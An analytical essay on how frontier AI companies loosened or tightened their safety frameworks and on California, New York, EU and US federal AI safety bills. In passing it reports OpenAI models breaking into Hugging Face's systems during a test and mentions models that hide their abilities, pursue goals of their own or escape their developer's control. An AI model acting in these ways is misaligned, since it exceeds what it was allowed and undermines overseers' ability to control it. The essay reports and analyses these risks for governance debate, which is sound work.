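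### What the companies changed

The table shows some of the main revisions. "Stricter" means that the new rule requires more of the company, whether or not it improves safety.

| Revision | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test them every six months | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test models' powers of persuasion | No such tests | Looser |
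| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate category for models that hide their abilities | A category for studying them | Slightly stricter |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for it | Stricter |
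| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A company plan, and industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No regular report on the risks of all its models | A report every three to six months | Stricter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Doubling" could refer to AI progress or to researchers' productivity | It refers to AI progress | Clearer |
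| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | RAND's second security level against misuse | The same level, plus defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other private groups | Stricter |

Some revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2026, it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to cover models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Replacing an expert is harder than helping one, but a well-funded team has far fewer resources than a state. Models could therefore reach the new threshold earlier or later than the old one, depending on which abilities they develop first.

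Even a change that only clarifies a rule can favour the company. Anthropic described its April 2026 clarification of "doubling" as minor, and the change did remove a real ambiguity. But Anthropic chose the interpretation that is probably harder to reach, a doubling of progress rather than of researchers' productivity. Researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make twice as much progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power or experimental results.

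Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly extended its framework. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security and a new set of capability levels. But it finds the new governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Promises to pause

The most important change concerned what a company would do if its safeguards were not ready. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its safety requirements. Version 2.2 of the policy still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable.

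Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 is plainly looser, stating that the company "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to its recommendations for the industry. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. But a company has that freedom without a policy, so the clarification did not restore the promise.

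Google DeepMind made a smaller change of this kind. In its first framework, the company said that if a model was approaching a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take further precautions. In the second version (Google DeepMind, 2025), it said its response "may involve" a pause. The first version already allowed an alternative to pausing, but it required the company to do something that would prevent the release of a dangerous model without safeguards.

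Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high-risk" models if it had reduced the dangers. This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds them.

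Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but filters reliably block such requests. Under the old framework, OpenAI could have rated the remaining risk as medium and released the model. Under the new one, it would rate the model's capability as "High", judge the filters sufficient and release it. The model is released in both cases, so this part of the revision mostly makes the framework clearer.

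The new wording makes it harder to tell how good the safeguards must be. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, praises the new version for addressing models that might act against the company's wishes while it uses them internally, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

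### What happens if a competitor goes first

All three companies have also made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the rival has changed the level of risk, announce that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the rule is looser than the first framework, which had no such clause.

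Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its second framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

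Anthropic's current policy commits the company to following the industry-wide recommendations, which are the strictest safeguards, only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The old policy applied the stricter safeguards unless a rival behaved badly. If Anthropic cannot find out what its rivals are doing, the old policy would therefore keep the safeguards in place, while the current one would not require them.

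The argument for such clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, blocking the same instructions in another model prevents less harm. But small increases in risk add up. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and five competitors each add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each competitor can say that it adds little, but together they double the risk to 2%.

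OpenAI's condition requires its safeguards to stay stronger than its rival's, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A third company with the same clause could also keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than the careless company's, and the worst developer would then set the standard for everyone.

The argument is also weaker for models that escape their developer's control, because a rival's reckless experiment does not make a company's own model any less likely to escape. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards because of a rival should therefore distinguish misuse from loss of control.

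### Changes made shortly before a model needed them

Anthropic's revision of May 14, 2025, is the clearest case. The company was about to introduce its third safety level, ASL-3, which required stronger protection against weapons misuse and theft of model weights. Version 2.2 of its framework changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

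Anthropic lowered the standard before it had to meet it, and called the revision minor. The company may have discovered while preparing the safeguards that it had promised something unrealistic. But it would also have learned then that the old rule might delay its model, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also came when one of its models was close to a threshold. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the policy then in force, a model with that ability would have required Anthropic to identify the main ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced the danger. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

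Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for automating entry-level research, and mentions only that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible. This makes the trigger looser, and it let the company avoid deciding whether it had crossed the old one. But the company did not avoid explaining itself, because the new policy requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to be reached.

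OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion when recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium was the highest level at which the old framework allowed release, so a higher rating could have blocked a model. OpenAI said it would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations. These restrictions may be a sensible way to deal with propaganda, but unlike the old threshold, they cannot require OpenAI to hold a model back.

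Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises the conditions a danger must now meet before OpenAI's framework covers it. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Gradual manipulation of many users could do serious harm without meeting these conditions.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level in the framework. Separately, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed.

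On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated this way. OpenAI could have avoided its own rule by raising the threshold before testing the model, but it did not. The timing of a rewrite is therefore a reason to compare the old and new rules, but it does not prove that the company wants to escape them.

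A company can also weaken a safety framework without changing its text, by weakening the team that applies it. Comparing published versions of the framework would not reveal this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

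Anthropic (2026) explains its February rewrite in more detail than most companies do. It had expected thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

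Anthropic also found that it might be unable to meet its higher safety levels alone. It cites RAND's judgement that the highest security level, designed to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

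The third reason is that a company may achieve nothing by stopping alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Better knowledge is a stronger reason to change a test or a threshold than to drop a promise to pause. If Anthropic can no longer tell whether a model is dangerous, it could just as well make a policy meant to prevent catastrophes more cautious. Anthropic says it did act cautiously in unclear cases and introduced the safeguards anyway, but under the rewritten policy it no longer promises to do so if the safeguards become too expensive or difficult.

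The argument against acting alone is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its own success. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Its chief executive describes this kind of influence as very strong in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If a leading company can raise other companies' standards by example, it can presumably lower them the same way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, raises the concern that competitors may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

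GovAI nevertheless thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. This is fair to Anthropic, because a false promise may stop a government from preparing for the company to break it. But honesty about these limits does not provide the protection that keeping the promise would have.

Critics answer that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns conflict with its commercial interests. He points out that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

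The critics are right that a framework cannot force the company that wrote it to do anything, but it can help outsiders see when the company weakens its commitments. Anthropic publishes its old versions and, for most revisions, a copy with the changes marked, which is how readers could find the altered footnote about insiders. Employees can also object more effectively when managers depart from a written rule than when there is no rule. But unlike a US agency changing a regulation, a company can announce a looser framework on the day it takes effect.

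Companies could make their safety frameworks more binding without waiting for a law. For example, they could let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones by six months. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to meet its original security standard when it activated ASL-3, or hold the model back. A company could still break the rule in a real emergency, but it would have to say so openly.

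### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

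He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports that he might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

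These decisions count against the view that companies write frameworks only for show. A model earns nothing while its release is delayed, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news about future products is especially unwelcome. It had also made progress on some less visible promises. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target.

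The delay may gain little time for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. At that rate, two or three weeks of delayed training would gain about one day, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

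The difference is so large partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its scientists can keep improving their methods and use the improvements when training begins in January. The delay can still be useful, because it gives Anthropic six weeks to improve the protections for its next model. The estimate doesn't measure that benefit, only how long the delay holds back dangerous capabilities. Having better security in place before the model is built reduces the risk of theft, even if the model is finished on almost the same date.

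Anthropic's least conspicuous measure, which might slow progress more, is an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop further models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

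All these figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty around the longer delays is high. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it has reason to find a six-week training delay inadequate. Even so, its estimate makes Anthropic's 14-day wait look more useful than the headlines suggested.

The six-week delay also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy, that stopping alone is useless or harmful. The most likely explanation for the delay is that a short pause gives up part of the company's lead without letting careless competitors overtake it. That distinction between short and long pauses is sensible, but it means that a company can sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic could have promised in advance to accept a delay of limited length when its safeguards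 are not ready, instead of dropping the promise altogether.

Amodei presented the delay as a recent company decision, not as something its policy required. A new chief executive or a stronger competitor could lead to a different decision next time. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The delay is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do in November 2026, but much weaker evidence that a framework can hold a company to a promise its leaders no longer want to keep.

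### Whether "capture" is the right word

A company writes its own voluntary framework, so it can loosen the rules without having to persuade or deceive an official or overcome opposition from an agency.

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture is of little use here, because it is meant to reveal hidden influence and AI companies write their own safety frameworks. The company's earlier promise provides a refutable account of the public interest, at least in the company's own view, and some of the revisions move away from it. Industry action was hard to prove at Boeing, but it is obvious here because the company wrote both versions. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise and OpenAI loosened one than to call either revision capture.

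The word would fit better if a law made the company's framework the legal standard, as the Interior Department did with the American Petroleum Institute's text. A company could then reduce its legal duties by editing its own document. Some laws now require frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI use separate documents to comply with them. Anthropic's current policy refers readers to a compliance framework for its duties under California's SB 53, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

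This separation has one advantage for the public, because a company that loosens its voluntary policy doesn't automatically loosen the document that officials enforce. But it also lets the company choose where to put each promise, and officials may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, however firmly it is worded. If companies moved their burdensome promises out of the legal document and officials allowed it under industry pressure, that would be much closer to corrosive capture than any of the revisions so far.

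## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

A company can loosen its own safety framework without asking anyone, but it has to persuade legislators to loosen a law. That usually leaves a record, because bills go through several versions, committees explain their amendments, and companies write letters. Researchers can use this record to compare what a company asked for with what the final law requires.

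### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made AI developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol. The state's attorney general would have been able to read the protocols without redactions.

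The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which Inside Global Tech describes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer wrote its own protocol, but it had to meet a legal standard of reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court could therefore find that a company had broken the law even though it had followed its protocol.

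The law firm Pillsbury put SB 1047's fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a training run with $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could reach $100 million. But Mowshowitz notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that these fines applied to violations that had already led to harm. He thought the bill's main effect would be transparency, because outsiders could read companies' protocols and examine their safety tests.

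The prospect of a de facto national standard set off what Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Elon Musk, who owned the newer developer xAI, supported the bill.

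In July 2024, Anthropic urged legislators to drop a planned new state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Critics say Anthropic watered the bill down. Its defenders say it was trying to weaken a strong bill enough for it to pass. The weakened bill still did not become law that year.

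These positions are hard to reconcile with the theory that leading companies want costly rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Google fought the bill even though they could have afforded the paperwork more easily than almost any rival. It would also have been especially difficult for developers of open models, who can't stop other people from removing the safeguards once the weights are published. Musk's support doesn't fit the theory either, but he may not have been thinking of xAI's profits, since he had warned about AI for years and was in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

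Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that small, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

A year later he signed SB 53, which also defines the models it covers by computing power. If that had been his decisive objection to the bill he vetoed, it should have applied to SB 53 too. SB 53's duties were much lighter, so he may have thought that a crude threshold mattered less. Either way, the vetoed bill's demands seem to have mattered more than his veto message suggests. Companies had lobbied against those demands, but that doesn't prove that their lobbying changed his mind.

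### What remained in SB 53

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one that meets a standard of reasonable care, publish it and follow it | Write one, publish it and follow it |
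| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 became weaker in the legislature. A California Assembly committee analysis lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, and dropped a provision letting the attorney general adjust the law by regulation. The opponents included business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce.

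This is unusually direct evidence that opposition weakened a safety bill. But the immediate loss was small, because the audits would not have started for five years. The higher revenue threshold also helped smaller companies rather than creating a barrier to entry. Losing the power to update the law may be the most serious change, because the legislature now has to pass a new statute whenever the technology makes the old one outdated.

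After the veto, Newsom also sought advice from a group of academics, including Cuéllar, the legal scholar who wrote about tobacco in Carpenter and Moss's book. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, which helps explain why SB 53 relies on disclosure. But it also favoured third-party assessment, so it does not explain why the audits were dropped.

One part of the bill became stricter. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law covers the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The damage threshold stayed at $1 billion, twice the figure in SB 1047.

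Companies took different positions on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI's proposal would have let a company satisfy a state law through commitments it had chosen to make to the EU or a federal agency.

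According to the same Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for safety plans. Suppose one company promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both then release a model without that test, California can fine the first company, but the second can argue that it judged the test inappropriate.

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation deals with this problem by requiring an agency to approve each company's rules. SB 53 doesn't require that approval, but unlike under a voluntary framework, a company that ignores its plan can be fined.

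### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in six months. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied for changes. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

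New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The final act therefore requires more of companies than California's SB 53, but much less than the version the legislature first approved. Like SB 53, it applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to protect them from smaller competitors.

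The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the code, the developer of such a model writes a safety framework, sends it to the European Commission's AI Office, reports serious incidents and generally arranges outside evaluation. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

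Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty.

The lower threshold and lack of a revenue test make European rules more likely than American ones to burden a smaller developer such as Mistral. But large companies did not publicly ask for that burden to exclude Mistral. Interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study said companies tried to raise the computing threshold, which would have exempted more of their competitors along with some of their own models.

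### From blocking state laws to replacing them

Companies that had lost arguments in some states could still ask Congress to override state law. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from hundreds of state AI bills. That spring the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

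By June 2026, OpenAI was asking for something more demanding. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes into national law what several states have already agreed on. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo annual outside audits. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI may have changed its mind about binding rules, or it may have accepted that they were coming, as Philip Morris seems to have done with tobacco regulation.

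The timing helped the company influence the debate. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Legislators looking for a plan may start from one they have already been given, which is what Wei and colleagues' interviewees meant by agenda-setting.

OpenAI also proposed that the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would evaluate the models and recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

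A deadline protects companies from the long queues that Sacks predicted, but it also means that Congress could weaken the evaluations by underfunding CAISI. Suppose the agency can evaluate six models a year before their deadlines and companies submit ten. The other four would then legally reach the public without a completed evaluation. A deadline that ran only while CAISI had a legally guaranteed level of funding would reduce this risk.

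If Congress had frozen state AI law through preemption in 2025, no state could have tried again to require audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 after opposition. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that required them. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, audits were the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws, and a federal proposal then built on them. OpenAI also included yearly audits in its proposal.

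Preemption might also help competition, because fifty different sets of reporting rules would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Preemption weakens safety only if the national law requires less than the states would have, now or later.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, says Congress should not override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Those proposals include government authority to block dangerous models, standards for outside evaluators, strong security, and fines based on global revenue that rise with repeated violations.

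Anthropic's thresholds also fit the entry-barrier theory better than OpenAI's general promise to protect startups. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would therefore cover a startup with no sales if it trained such a model and spent that much. Covering the startup might slow a competitor, but there is also a good safety reason to do it, since a lack of sales does not make a model safer.

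### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override too much state law. He argued that Congress should fix the draft.

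On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-safety part of the June draft as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but permanent. The June draft included protections for whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but the July bill does not.

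The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on larger developers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did so. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

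These tiers favour challengers, since the heaviest duties fall on the companies with the most money. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not have to write a safety framework. Anthropic's June proposal would have covered that laboratory, because a developer had to meet only one of the tests.

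The bill also fixes the main weakness of SB 53. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so a company that promised only "appropriate testing" could fall below the legal minimum. A company whose framework exceeded the minimum could still loosen it to that level and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the national rules.

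Officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for the same abilities by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁵ next year, well below the threshold, and Congress would have to change the law to cover it. This restriction protects small developers from officials who want more power, but it could leave the Commerce Department without authority over models that had become dangerous.

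The secretary of commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but it could not go to court, except with constitutional claims, until the secretary issued a final order. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A court could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or broke the law.

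The bill would also limit the government by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to punish a company could not do so by declaring its model an emergency under a vaguer law. Critics who describe the bill simply as the stronger one tend to overlook this protection.

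### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The two bills differ more in who decides and what officials may require.

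| | OpenAI's proposal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers | Organisations that CAISI certifies | For the largest developers, organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Who may block a model | CAISI may not | The secretary of commerce, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
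| Whether officials may set standards | CAISI would develop them for assessments | Yes, for frameworks and evaluators | No |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress would override them | Congress would override rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Congress would override similar rules and bar states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim's first objection is that evaluators would need no licence. Bullock wrote on X that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

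To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to present a detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

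The instruction could matter in uncertain cases, even though a court that had just found an imminent catastrophic risk would hardly forget about it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do $2 billion of damage in a week. Leaving it available for the week has an expected cost of $100 million. If blocking it would cost customers and the developer $50 million, the government should block it, even though it is probably safe. With these figures, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2.5%. A judge who sees a detailed estimate of the $50 million and thinks of the danger as merely a small probability may well decide against blocking the model.

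Unlike the FRONTIER Act's preemption, the draft's would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law. If he is right, the draft would leave oversight weaker, at least in this respect, than no new federal law would.

Finally, Hashim objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, said a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

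Critics also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Such provisions are useful because a company may have a dangerous system in-house long before it sells one, as Anthropic's policy on automated research, described earlier, shows.

Anthropic's draft is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. A company that wanted an entry barrier would probably have asked for expensive licensed evaluations and government approval before release. The draft made evaluations easier to obtain and models harder to block, which would benefit OpenAI and Meta as much as Anthropic. If it was an attempt at capture, it was the corrosive kind, not the kind Sacks had accused the company of.

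Anthropic's draft also fell short of what the company had asked for in June, which included standards for evaluators and rules that could start light and become stricter as the technology advanced. The draft gave officials no power to set either. Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its June framework. By that condition, the draft should not have overridden state law.

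### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted to become law. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to draft as legislation.

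On preemption, he said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. That would address two of the critics' main complaints. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about a law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level, and that Anthropic needs to respond to the full range of concerns about preemption.

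Cimino defended the role of the courts. He argued that halting a model is a substantial power and that the law should guard against its abuse, though the bar should not be so high that the government never uses it. He compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. He said Anthropic had copied its threshold for the size of the harm from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold.

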